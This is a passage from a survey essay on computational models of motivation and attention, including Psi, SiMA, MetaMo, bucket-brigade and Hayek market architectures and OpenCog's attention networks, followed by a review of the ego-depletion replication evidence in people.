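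Each need in Psi has its own tank, so the needs don't draw on a shared limited resource, and all the urges can grow at once. The leading motive determines what the agent does under a nearly winner-take-all rule, though the agent can notice opportunities for other goals along the way. The modulators come closer to allocating a limited resource, because more detailed processing takes more time, but they balance speed against care rather than dividing processing among needs.

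Dörner's group compared how Psi and people played simulation games, and Bach built MicroPsi as working software for simulated agents. A good match between Psi's play and people's would support the architecture as a whole more than any single part of it, since needs, modulators, memory and planning all affect how an agent plays.

### Freud's quota of affect as a number

Engineers at the Vienna University of Technology worked with psychoanalysts to program Freud's model of the mind. They called the project ARS, and in January 2015 renamed it SiMA, for "Simulation of the Mental Apparatus and Applications". Freud's "quota of affect", the amount of excitation attached to an idea, became a variable. Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich (2014), in *A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents*, measure it from 0 to 1 to express how much something matters to the agent. They replace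 "psychic energy" with "psychic intensity", because energy belongs to the vocabulary of physics and is misleading even as a metaphor. They prefer to compare it to money, because it doesn't matter what money is physically made of.

*Simulation of Foundational Human Information-Processing in Social Context* (Schaat, 2016) describes a simulated agent, Adam, who has an empty stomach and low blood sugar. A personality parameter converts this bodily tension into a quota of affect for hunger. Another parameter splits the quota into an aggressive part and a "libidinous" part, which the agent can satisfy with different actions. Each part then activates memories of objects and actions that have satisfied hunger before, and gives the highest values to those that did so best, which in Adam's case is the memory of eating a Schnitzel.

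Next, a process called neutralisation removes a fixed proportion of every drive's quota and makes it available for planning, focusing attention and other kinds of controlled thought. Suppose Adam's hunger has a quota of 0.8, split into an aggressive part of 0.6 and another part of 0.2. Taking a quarter of each leaves the drives with 0.45 and 0.15, and the remaining 0.2 goes into a temporary store.

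*F56*, the SIMA wiki's documentation for this process, explains how the program divides its store of neutralised intensity. Each part of the program that needs some has a fixed strength and requests an amount. Its priority is its strength multiplied by its request, and the program divides the store in proportion to these priorities. Suppose the store holds 0.2, planning has a strength of 0.6 and requests 0.2, and attention has a strength of 0.4 and requests 0.1. Their priorities are 0.12 and 0.04, so planning gets 0.15 and attention gets 0.05, both less than they requested.

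The store has to divide its contents before the current requests arrive, so it estimates those requests from the previous five steps. If something suddenly demands Adam's attention, the estimate will be too low at first.

SiMA thus contains a real budget. The four amounts in the example, 0.45, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.05, add up to the original 0.8, and a higher rate of neutralisation leaves more for planning and less for the drives. But the budget covers only part of the system, because the quota works as a weight when drives give value to memories, and one Schnitzel can receive value from several drives at once. The total also varies with the state of the body. Eating lowers the tension, and the program records the drop in the quota as pleasure.

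Some actions have no such effect on the body. If Adam shares his Schnitzel, the program uses his perception of the act, and his memories of which drives it satisfies, to lower those drives' quotas directly. Using neutralised intensity also produces pleasure, so the agent gets some satisfaction from thinking as well as from eating.

Neutralised intensity comes out of the drives, so an agent with strong unmet needs has more of it than a contented one. If a meal cut Adam's quota from 0.8 to 0.2, the same rate of neutralisation would supply only 0.05 for thought. Schaat accepts that the ability to reflect depends indirectly on the drives, but it is odd that an agent with no other strong drives would reflect less after a meal, whether or not it had anything difficult to think about.

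Schaat and colleagues report one of the project's simulations of its model, in which two agents meet near a schnitzel. The first has a personality that makes most of its quota aggressive and neutralises very little. The second resembles the first agent's brother, whom the first associates with anger when food is around. The first agent hits the second, which lowers the first agent's aggressive drives, raises its pleasure and joy, and reduces its anxiety.

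*Popper Revisited*, by Doblhammer, Jakubec and colleagues, presents this kind of work as a reply to the philosopher Karl Popper, who complained that psychoanalysis could explain any behaviour and so could not be proved wrong. Programming the theory does require removing contradictions and filling in missing steps. But the fight over the Schnitzel is weak evidence about people, because the team first described the behaviour with psychoanalysts and then built functions to produce it. In Schaat's later simulations, agents were cooperative, aggressive or evasive depending on their personality, surroundings and internal state. A model this flexible is still open to Popper's complaint unless someone first measures a person's parameters and then predicts what that person will do.

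### MetaMo: a goal state and a modulator state

Ruiting Lian and Ben Goertzel presented MetaMo, a general framework for motivation in artificial agents, in 2025. As Mikeda and Goertzel summarise it, an agent's motivational state consists of its goals, G, and its modulators, M. At every step the agent appraises what the situation implies for its goals and modulators, and then decides what to do. The whole update is F = D ∘ Ψ, where Ψ is appraisal and D is decision.

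Two "overgoals" sit above the ordinary goals. Individuation favours a stable identity, safety limits and caution, while transcendence favours exploration and growth. Lian and Goertzel don't want either to dominate, since an agent with only individuation would be rigid and one with only transcendence would be reckless.

MetaMo also requires the update to be stable, in the following sense:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1

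Here x and y are two possible motivational states, d is the distance between them, and ε is a small allowance. With c = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, two states that start 0.40 apart can be at most 0.21 apart after one step, 0.115 after two, and about 0.02 in the long run. A slight change of mood therefore can't grow into a completely different set of priorities over a few steps. The condition doesn't guarantee that the priorities are good, since an agent that settled into ignoring its user after every disturbance would satisfy it.

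The condition is also hard to combine with Psi's leading motive. Two nearly identical agents might differ only in that one is slightly hungrier than it is thirsty and the other slightly thirstier than it is hungry. Under Psi's rule, the first commits to food and the second to water, and the threshold against switching then holds each to its choice. If the motivational state includes that commitment, the distance between the agents' states has grown. A designer could allow for this by making ε large, but then the condition would exclude little.

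### Needs for an agent that only talks

Mikeda and Goertzel apply MetaMo to conversational agents, whose actions are mostly replies, searches and silences. They replace food and water with needs such as competence, reducing uncertainty, affiliation, legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits) and nurturing the user. The agent tries to keep each need within an acceptable range, so it should not nurture someone endlessly, as it might if more nurturing always counted as better. A utility function with its highest values inside that range could represent this too, so the design differs from pursuing unlimited goals more than from maximising as such.

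Each need produces an urge that can rise steeply as the deficit grows. The urges then set the modulators, and the agent appraises the user's message in light of them. In one example, a meditation guide talks to a student in distress. The needs for nurturing and competence become pressing, arousal rises, and the agent chooses to express empathy and then guide the student's breathing. It could also have chosen to say nothing, which counts as an action in this design. In another example, a research assistant asks what a vague request means before searching, because asking is the best way to reduce its uncertainty.

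The agent scores each possible action with this formula:

score(a) = Σ wᵢ · (average of the considerations for a under goal i) · Π (1 − objection)

The sum runs over the goals, wᵢ is the weight of goal i, and the average is a geometric mean, so a high value on one consideration can't mask a very low value on another. The product runs over the objections to the action under the same goal. Mikeda and Goertzel intend this product to work almost as a veto, especially for safety and legitimacy.

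As written, the veto can fail. Suppose nurturing and legitimacy each have a weight of 0.5. One reply averages 0.9 for nurturing and 0.8 for legitimacy, but has a decisive objection of 1 under legitimacy. The objection reduces the legitimacy term to zero but doesn't change the nurturing term, so the reply scores 0.45. A harmless reply that averages 0.4 on both goals scores 0.40, so the agent picks the illegitimate one. To prevent this, a designer would have to enter the same objection under every goal or apply the product to the whole sum.

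The agent also has a fast way of choosing, which responds to the most pressing need, and a slow one, which weighs all the goals. It weights the fast preferences by λ and the slow ones by 1 − λ, and λ rises with urgency and arousal. These weights always add up to 1 and are the only conserved quantity in the design, but they divide influence between the two ways of choosing. The needs have no fixed total to share. Even a high λ saves no reasoning, because the agent must still work out the slow preferences to apply the formula. Mikeda and Goertzel say that a user in crisis can't wait for long calculations, so an actual program would have to cut the slow process short.

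The overgoals control how quickly the motivational state can change. In each cycle it moves a fraction α of the way towards its new target, where

α = α₀ · (1 − individuation) + β₀ · transcendence

With α₀ = 0.4 and β₀ = 0.2, an agent with individuation of 0.9 and transcendence of 0.1 moves 6% of the way. With individuation of 0.2 and transcendence of 0.8, it moves 48%. The two overgoals have opposite effects, but both can be high at once because the formula does not require one to fall when the other rises.

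Mikeda and Goertzel describe their paper as an architectural synthesis, not a complete implemented system. The meditation guide and the research assistant are worked examples, with no results from real conversations. Mikeda and Goertzel also acknowledge that they have not yet connected their scoring rule mathematically to MetaMo's stability condition.

### Survival energy as a common currency

Beaudoin and Sloman doubted that an agent's needs have a common unit. Kolonin and Krykov (2026), in *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, propose one, "survival energy". They first define it as the biological or electrical energy that a system needs for its internal processes and its actions in the world. They then extend it to a "universal currency" for comparing all needs, including psychological ones, and warn that they don't mean energy in a direct physical sense. A need for status, for example,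 would count according to how much meeting it is likely to help the system survive in the future.

In their mathematics, each need has a long-term priority, x, and a current level of dissatisfaction, y. The motivation to satisfy a need is x times y. The reward for an action is the fall in dissatisfaction, weighted by priority and summed over the needs:

reward = Σ xᵢ · (yᵢ before − yᵢ after)

Suppose food has a priority of 0.8 and a dissatisfaction of 0.5, while company has a priority of 0.3 and a dissatisfaction of 0.9. Multiplying priority by dissatisfaction gives a motivation of 0.40 for food and 0.27 for company. A meal that lowers the dissatisfaction with food by 0.3 earns a reward of 0.24, and a conversation that lowers the dissatisfaction with company by 0.6 earns 0.18. The agent compares the two without spending any resource on either, and satisfying one need leaves the other unchanged.

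Survival energy is therefore a currency only in the sense that it is a common scale. The agent must also consider how much real energy its actions use, but this enters the learning rule separately, as an efficiency term. The agent chooses actions much as in standard decision theory, by picking the future state with the best combination of learned utility and probability. Kolonin and Krykov add the idea, from prospect theory, that gains and losses can carry different weights.

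Kolonin and Krykov ran a small agent that had to learn to play ping-pong against a wall. It had four needs: earning the reward for returning the ball, avoiding the penalty for missing it, novelty, and being able to predict what happens, which is nearly the opposite of novelty. They varied the priorities of the first two. When avoiding penalties counted as much as earning rewards, the agent learned more slowly, and under some conditions it never learned to play, because the penalties discouraged it from trying anything new. When rewards counted for more than penalties, it learned under all the conditions they tried. The experiment shows that the relative weight of needs can decide whether an agent learns at all. It doesn't test survival energy as a way of setting those weights, because the game had no energy budget.

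## Markets inside an agent, 1985 to 2026

Kolonin and Krykov's agent measures its needs in survival energy, but no part of it pays another. Other researchers have built programs whose parts do earn and spend a currency, mostly to solve a learning problem called credit assignment. A program that takes fifty actions and then receives a reward has to work out which of the fifty helped. In a market, a part that does something useful can sell the result to whichever part acts next, so it gets paid without anyone tracing the whole sequence.

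### Holland's bucket brigade

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, designed such a market for programs made of many simple rules. A rule has a condition and an action, and the action is to post a message that other rules may respond to. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, also gave each rule a strength, which serves as both its reputation and its money. Rules whose conditions match the current messages bid for the chance to act:

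bid = c × specificity × strength

Here c is a constant well below 1, such as 1/8, and a rule is more specific when its condition requires more. The rules with the highest bids post their messages, and each transfers the amount of its bid from its own strength to the rules whose messages satisfied its condition. When a reward arrives from the environment, the rules active then share it equally.

Suppose rules A, B and C always act in that order. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength, and C earns a reward of 50 each time it acts. In the first run, every rule pays 10. A and B each get 10 back from the rule after them and stay at 100, while C gets the reward and rises to 140. In the second run, C bids 14, so B gains 4. A gains nothing until the third run, when it gains 0.4. Holland estimated that credit needs about n repetitions to travel back n steps. He thought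 a general rule could speed this up by staying active through a whole plan, such as going home. It would collect the reward at the end and, the next time the plan ran, pay the rule that started it.

The payments also penalize some free riders. A rule that posts the message C responds to, without bringing about the situation C needs, pays its bid and gets nothing back because C doesn't act. But other free riders still benefit, because the reward is shared equally among all the rules active when it arrives, even those whose actions were useless or harmful.

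### Baum's Hayek machine

Eric Baum, a researcher at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, thought that loopholes like this explained why Holland's systems rarely built chains of more than a few rules. His own system, Hayek, is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes the system's third version.

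Hayek consists of modules, small computer programs that each have their own wealth. One module at a time owns the world, and only the owner can act on it. Before each turn, every module simulates its actions and calculates a value for the state they would lead to. It bids that value or its entire wealth, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner, carries out its actions, and collects any reward from the world. It then receives the winning bid in the next auction.

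With invented numbers, a successful sequence of three modules that stack blocks might look like this:

| Module | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner (removes wrong blocks) | 2 | 6 from the stacker | 4 |
| Stacker (adds the right blocks) | 6 | 9 from the closer | 3 |
| Closer (declares the job done) | 9 | 10 from the world | 1 |

The three profits add up to 8, which is the reward of 10 minus the 2 the cleaner paid to start. The modules can't make more than this in total, however they trade.

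A module with more than ten times the standard starting sum creates a mutated copy of itself, funds the copy from its own wealth, and takes about a tenth of the copy's profits. The system removes any module whose wealth falls below its starting capital. It also charges a tiny tax for every instruction a module executes, which puts slow programs at a disadvantage.

Baum's design requires that everything belong to some module, that trades be voluntary, and that money be conserved, so that whatever one module pays, another receives. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding the other modules, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

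A module that does nothing to the blocks shows why conservation matters. If it bids 7 after the cleaner has finished, it beats the stacker and pays the cleaner 7. The blocks haven't changed, so the stacker then buys the world for 6, and the idle module loses 1. If the idle module bids less than 6, it never wins. A module profits only if it leaves the world in a state that a later module will pay more for, and the later module can afford to pay more only if the world eventually yields a larger reward.

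If a bug credits every seller with 1 more than the buyer paid, the idle module can bid 6.5, win, and receive 7 for the unchanged blocks. It makes 0.5 for doing nothing, and a group of idle modules could sell the world to one another forever. Baum and Durdanovic had bugs of this kind more than once. Each time, modules that exploited the new money spread, and cooperation on the actual problems disappeared. When money drained out too fast, the economy collapsed into essentially random modules.

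The argument assumes that the other modules make only profitable trades, but modules that start as random code don't. Baum and Durdanovic relied on bankruptcy to remove the ones that overpay.

As a motivational resource, Hayek's money is a stock. Trades between modules conserve it, rewards add to it, and taxes remove some. Modules bid it for the right to act, and only the highest bidder acts. Bids are a poor way to express urgency, because they have to rise, on average, along the chain towards the reward. If a designer set a high bid for an urgent first step and a low bid for the routine step after it, the module for the first step would pay more than it received and go broke.

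### Stacking blocks

Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. One stack is a template. The other three contain the same blocks in a random arrangement, and Hayek has to rebuild the template on one of them, moving one block at a time. It gets a reward only if the copy is perfect and it declares the job done. A person can program a solution fairly easily, but Hayek started from random code, and the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of blocks.

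Hayek solved nearly all problems with a template of 100 blocks when it had a built-in function that counts how many blocks are already right. Its best run solved almost 90% of problems with 200 blocks and three colours, after about a week of learning on a 450 MHz computer. The finished system had more than a thousand modules, most of them stackers that each tried a different way of adding blocks. Hundreds acted in sequence on a single problem, with no reward until the end.

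Baum and Durdanovic gave the same counting function to a neural network, which solved templates of about eight blocks on an easier version of the puzzle. Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs without a market, reached four or five. Without the counting function, Hayek still reached about 50 blocks by evolving an approximation to it. Another researcher's planning program had solved a 100-block problem in 11 minutes, but it was given the goal, and its blocks all started unstacked on the table.

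The most direct evidence for the economic principles comes from runs in which Baum and Durdanovic broke one of them. In some, they chose the auction's winner at random, with higher bidders more likely to win. An owner could then lose the world even after outbidding everyone, which violates its property rights. These runs never solved problems with more than six blocks, even with the counting function.

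On Rubik's cube, Hayek got about halfway and then stopped improving because the next useful sequence of moves was too long to arise by mutation. Prices can reward a good module once it exists, but something else has to produce it.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the success on blocks. In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (2001), Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber rebuilt the fourth version of Hayek, which Baum and Durdanovic had reported could solve templates of any height. When Kwee and colleagues hand-coded the five modules of that solution, the system reached 30 blocks within 1,000 problems, but when it had to find its own modules, it typically got stuck at five. They wrote that keeping Hayek stable "still seems to remain an art". They had changed several details, including giving the same reward for small and large problems, so the failure may not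 be entirely due to Hayek's design. Their version did learn a small maze that required remembering one bit of information.

### Attention as two currencies

Hayek's modules compete to act. *Economic Attention Networks*, a 2009 paper by Iklé, Pitt and two colleagues, describes a way to use currencies to divide attention among the contents of a program's memory. One of the colleagues, Ben Goertzel, later worked on MetaMo. The four built their design into OpenCog, an open-source project that aims at general artificial intelligence. OpenCog's memory is a network of "atoms", which are nodes such as "cat" and the links between them.

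Each atom holds two currencies. Short-term importance (STI) represents how urgently the program needs the atom now and guides the use of processor time. Atoms with STI above a threshold form the attentional focus. Long-term importance (LTI) represents the value of keeping the atom in memory, and the program periodically removes the atoms with the least LTI. An atom can't exchange one currency for the other, so a fact can be worth keeping even when the program doesn't need it now.

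A central bank holds whatever currency the atoms don't. When a process such as logical reasoning finds an atom useful, it sends the atom a stimulus, and the bank pays the atom wages. Atoms pay rent back to the bank. In the version that Iklé and colleagues analysed, an atom's STI, s, changes as follows:

s becomes s − rent + wages

rent = R · max(0, ½ log(20s / M)) if s is above zero, and nothing otherwise

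wages = W / k for each of the k stimulated atoms, and W / (n − k) for each of the others

M is the highest recent STI, n is the number of atoms, and R and W set the general levels of rent and wages. An atom with less than a twentieth of the highest STI pays no rent. Atoms that no process has stimulated still receive wages, but in a large network they are usually the great majority, and each receives very little.

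Each atom in the focus then passes some of its STI along its links, which record how often two atoms have been in the focus together. This step, called diffusion, multiplies the list of STI levels by a matrix D. Each column of D gives the share of STI that one atom keeps and the share it passes to each other atom, so every column adds up to 1. Finally, if the atoms together hold too much STI, a tax of the same amount on every atom returns the excess to the bank.

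Here is one cycle for the atoms "cat", "fur" and "allergy", after a reasoning process has used "fur". R is 4, W is 6, M is 40, and the focus begins at 12. "Cat" passes 10% of its STI to "fur". "Fur" passes 10% to "cat" and 50% to "allergy". The bank aims for the atoms to hold 55 between them. (The numbers are invented, and the example skips a rescaling of the levels around the diffusion step.)

| After | Cat | Fur | Allergy | Bank | Total |
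|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 38.0 | 100 |
| Rent (6.0, 4.6 and 0) | 34.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 48.6 | 100 |
| Wages (3, 6 and 3) | 37.0 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 36.6 | 100 |
| Diffusion | 35.4 | 12.3 | 15.7 | 36.6 | 100 |
| Tax (2.8 each) | 32.6 | 9.5 | 12.9 | 45.0 | 100 |

No process stimulated "allergy", but it has entered the focus because it has a strong link to "fur". "Fur" received the highest wage but has dropped out because it passed on more than half of what it had.

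In ordinary spreading activation, a node keeps its own activation when it excites its neighbours. With the same links, diffusion would have left "cat" at 39.1, "fur" at 25.1 and "allergy" at 15.7. All three would be in the focus, and the total across the atoms would have grown from 63.4 to 79.9. Without some kind of decay, it would keep growing. Maes's network prevents this by rescaling every module's activation after each cycle, so every module loses activation in proportion to its level. In an economic attention network, the atom that sends STI loses the amount it sends.

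The total stays constant only if it includes the bank, since wages and rent change how much the atoms hold. Iklé and colleagues also let the program create or destroy currency in unusual circumstances. Unlike Hayek's modules, atoms do not bid. They receive wages because another process has found them useful, so the network depends on that process to judge value.

### Results from the attention network

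Iklé and colleagues offer a theorem that the network settles down. It concerns a version in which the atoms above the threshold don't all trade automatically. Instead, an atom with STI s trades with probability

½ (tanh(shape · (s − boundary)) + 1)

The larger the shape parameter, the more abruptly this probability rises near the boundary of the focus. The theorem requires shape to lie between 0 and the smaller of 2 and 2M / (M − 20), where M is the highest recent STI. When M is above 20, the limit is 2. They argue that the dynamics converge to a fixed point under this condition. But the proof combines only the rent-and-wages step with the probability of trading, for one atom at a time. It leaves out the trades themselves, so it doesn't establish that a whole network settles, or that it settles on the memory the program was meant to retrieve.

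They also designed a second version, which gives welfare payments to atoms that spend more than they receive and puts extra taxes on those that spend less. With suitable settings, this version should move towards a state in which no atom makes a profit or a loss. That state suits a memory that has to settle on an answer, though Iklé and colleagues note that it isn't always desirable.

Iklé and colleagues tested the first version by storing patterns in the network and trying to recover them from noisy cues. The usual comparison for this task is a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that completes patterns. With the same number of nodes and links, the two networks could store a similar number of memories, but only when each memory was small enough to fit inside the attentional focus. The researchers described these results as preliminary and gave no figures.

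The network's main purpose, though, is to help other processes decide what to think about. Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues tested this in *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation* (2014), using OpenCog's probabilistic logic system, which has to choose facts to combine at every step. They used two standard problems. The first was to estimate how likely several people are to have cancer, given who smokes and who is friends with whom. The second was to sort research papers into categories by their authors and citations. The logic system did well enough alone, and the attention network added little.

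Harrigan and colleagues attribute the result to both problems being relatively easy and containing almost nothing irrelevant for attention to filter out. They predicted that the network would help if the smoking problem included a lot of unrelated information about the people.

The OpenCog researchers later tried something close to this by adding random smokers and their friends. Without the attention network, the logic system failed to reach the right conclusions once the noise was appreciable. With the network, the time needed stayed in roughly the same range as the noise increased. To get this result, they had to cap the focus at 30 atoms, because the threshold alone sometimes let in too many, and rebalance rent and wages on every cycle. This is still a toy problem, but the result supports their explanation of the earlier failure.

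Developers are now moving the attention network to Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, which has its own programming language, MeTTa. iCog Labs' documentation for the new version, *Economic Attention Networks (ECAN)*, describes the same two currencies and the links that direct their flow. As of June 2026, the code included tests and an experiment that uses WordNet and ConceptNet, two large databases of words and everyday concepts. The documentation reports no results, so the evidence for the network still comes from the older experiments.

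### Do prices assign credit correctly?

In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), Baum claimed that a module's price comes to estimate the future reward from using it, that the market then selects the module with the highest estimate, and that a new module can enter only if it has higher expected utility than its direct competitors.

Hayek's bids on a sliding-car puzzle called Rush Hour fit the first claim well. In one solution, five successive winning bids were 6.7, 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9. The bids rose as Hayek neared the solution, and the last one was only slightly above the reward of 13. Bids stayed low on problems that Hayek failed to solve.

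Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, knew of no proof that the bucket brigade, Hayek or similar systems maximise the reward of the system as a whole. They showed that the system behaves optimally if every module bids what its action is worth, counting all later rewards and assuming that the best modules act afterwards. The difficulty is giving modules an incentive to bid that amount.

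Hayek's auction can underpay a module for the state it produces. Suppose module X can earn 9 by acting on the current state and module Y can earn 7. X needs to bid only a little over 7 to win. The module that produced the state then receives about 7 for something worth 9, and every module before it may be underpaid as well.

Chang and colleagues therefore used a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. X now pays 7 whether it bids 8 or 9, so it gains nothing by bidding low. But the seller should still receive 9, the true value, so 2 units of money have to be created from nothing. They fix this by giving every module a clone. X's clone also bids 9, so X pays 9 and the seller receives 9. Money is conserved again, and X makes no profit, as in a perfectly competitive market.

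Under these rules, bidding the true value is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no module can do better by changing only its own bid. A market can therefore assign credit correctly, but modules that start from random bids may not learn to bid the true value, because each module's earnings depend on the bids of others that are still learning.

At this equilibrium, the market behaves like an agent that maximises expected utility, because the modules together choose the actions with the highest expected reward. The currency is a way of calculating what to do and adds no motives of its own. Away from equilibrium, the two can behave differently. In Hayek, a module can't bid more than it owns, so if X had only 3 units of wealth, Y would win with its bid of 7, although X's action was worth more. A maximiser would choose X's action regardless of how much X had earned in the past.

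Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt Hayek with language models. All the agents in their economy run on the same model and differ only in their prompts. In the financial research task, for example, each agent can use only one of four tools. At each step, the agents that judge themselves suited to the current situation bid, and the highest bidder acts and pays the agent that acted before it. Agents pay rent between tasks. Rich agents produce slightly altered copies, and bankrupt agents are replaced by versions with corrected prompts.

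The headline result in mathematics is a rise in accuracy from 15.9% to 57.0% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The same model scores 51.9% when it tackles the problems alone without restrictions. But 57.0% comes from the best run. The average was 43.9%, which is worse than the model working alone. In financial research, the economy was ahead on average too, and Qi and colleagues also removed its components one at a time:

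| Version | Average accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with every tool | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No copies of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No corrected versions of bankrupt agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction lowered scores by 4.5 points on average, and removing the corrected versions lowered them by 26.5. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewriting prompts after failures rather than from letting bids decide which agent acts. Prices could still matter indirectly, since an agent's earnings determine whether the system copies or replaces it. Testing this would require keeping the copying and replacement but dividing each reward equally among the agents that took part.

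Baum's first claim also applies less well to this economy, because its prices barely adjust with experience. Each agent's bid is fixed when it joins, at slightly more than the highest rival bid the first time it is eligible to act. This guarantees it one trial. An agent whose bid is too high can't lower it and eventually goes bankrupt. The economy was less fragile than Hayek. Multiplying the rent by ten, quadrupling the rewards, or cutting them to a fifth reduced average accuracy in mathematics by only two to five points. It was also much smaller. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, the team had tested societies of 10 to 17 agents, while Hayek had a thousand or more modules.

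Hayek and its successors all sell the whole world as a single item. A module that is good at one small job must still put a price on everything, and no other module can act while it owns the world. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) proposes dividing the world into separate goods, so that many modules can each own and work on a part. Two problems remain open. Finding prices at which all the goods sell is often computationally intractable, especially when the value of one good depends on owning another. It also isn't clear how to decide which part each module owns if the modules see only part of the world.

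## Does willpower run out? The evidence on a depletable resource in people, 1998 to 2026

In 1998 the American psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that people's willpower is a limited stock, like the money in Baum and Durdanovic's Hayek. In their theory, resisting food, hiding a feeling and sticking at a dull job all draw on the same stock, which takes time to refill. They called the state of having little left "ego depletion", in reference to Freud.

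The theory makes three claims that need separate evidence: self-control gets worse with use, different kinds of self-control share one store, and that store is a bodily fuel. Baumeister's group added the third claim later. Self-control could get worse with use without a shared store, just as running tires a person's legs but not their hearing. A shared limit also need not be a fuel, since in Kahneman's theory tasks share a capacity that never runs down.

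### Cookies, radishes and lemonade

In the best-known experiment of 1998, hungry students sat in a room that smelled of fresh chocolate cookies. Some ate the cookies, while others had to eat radishes and leave the cookies alone. They then tried to trace geometric figures, not knowing that the rules made this impossible. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for the cookie eaters and about 21 for a group that had seen no food. In another experiment from the same period, people who had been trying not to think about something found it harder to stifle their laughter afterwards.

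Most later studies use the same two-task design, described in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021). Some participants start with a task that demands self-control and others with an easier version of it. Everyone then does the same second task. If the groups perform differently on the second task, the first task had an effect that carried over, and if the two tasks have little in common, that effect is fairly general. But the design can't show whether people were unable to continue or unwilling to. The radish eaters may have felt that they had already done enough for the experimenter. The design also doesn't measure a supply of anything, so on its own it can't show whether self-control uses up a fuel.

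In 2007, Matthew Gailliot, Baumeister and others proposed that glucose fuels self-control. They reported that self-control lowered the glucose in people's blood, and that lemonade made with sugar restored their performance while lemonade with artificial sweetener did not. Later papers have challenged this hypothesis. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control*, point out that the brain's total energy use is thought to stay roughly constant whatever a person is thinking about. A general shortage of glucose should also impair other functions, such as vision, and not just self-control. In 2012, Daniel Molden and colleagues reported that rinsing the mouth with a sugary drink and spitting it out also helped, which would mean the sugar acts more like a reward than a fuel. According to *Exercising self-control increases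 responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* (2025), meta-analyses have also cast doubt on the glucose explanation.

The broader theory still looked secure in 2010, when Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 tests from 83 studies. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, give the average effect as d = 0.62, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who had done the demanding task first would do worse than about 73% of those who had not.

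But journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds a large effect, so an average of published studies can be too high. When Evan Carter and Michael McCullough corrected for this, the effect disappeared, and one method reversed its sign, according to *Cognitive Reserve?* A second meta-analysis by Carter and others included unpublished studies. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* reports that it found a reliable effect only when the second task was a standardised test. Researchers who use statistical corrections have to guess what the missing studies found, so they needed new data to settle the dispute.

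### Replications in many laboratories

Hagger helped lead the first large replication, in 2016. It was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analyses before they saw the data. Twenty-three laboratories tested 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.15, which includes zero and is far below 0.62.

Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected to the first task, a computerised search for the letter "e". In the traditional version, everyone spends several minutes crossing out every "e" on a page, and the demanding part is breaking that habit when the rule changes. The computer version skipped the stage that forms the habit. Baumeister and Vohs had approved the task beforehand, but in a reply quoted in Discover Magazine's *The end of ego depletion theory*, they said they had felt pressed to suggest something quickly. They said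 their approval had meant "Sure, go ahead", and that they did not regard the task as a definitive test. They promised a replication of their own.

In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Brandon Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Experts in depletion suggested the tasks, and the laboratories rated how well each would work. In 20 laboratories, participants crossed out every "e" for seven minutes. For the next eight minutes, they either carried on or switched to a rule that depended on the neighbouring vowels. They then attempted tracing puzzles, most of them impossible, as in 1998. In the other 16 laboratories, participants wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, either freely or without using the letters A and N, and then answered questions that call for careful estimation, such as how many seeds a watermelon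 has.

The overall effect was 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. Vohs and colleagues had expected an effect nearer 0.30, halfway between the estimates from the old meta-analysis and the 2016 replication. Their data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as under that prediction.

The separate results make a draining store seem even less plausible. The writing task felt far more demanding than its easy version (d = 3.09), while the gap for the letter task was much smaller (d = 0.46). If effort drains a store, the writers should have shown a larger effect afterwards, but the effect on their estimates was 0.01, against 0.12 for the tracing puzzles. This comparison is limited because the second tasks also differed, and guessing about watermelon seeds may be a poor measure of self-control. People who had followed the harder letter rule gave up on the puzzles only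 about 27 seconds sooner, in a task that people kept up for nearly 17 minutes, compared with a difference of more than ten minutes in 1998.

A small effect may still exist. The preregistered rules excluded 30% of the participants, and when Vohs and colleagues put them back in, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. Another project in 2021, led by Junhua Dang, found an effect of 0.10. A study needs about 5,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08, and the cookie experiment had 67. However, *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* found no depletion in the data from Many Labs 3, another large collaboration.

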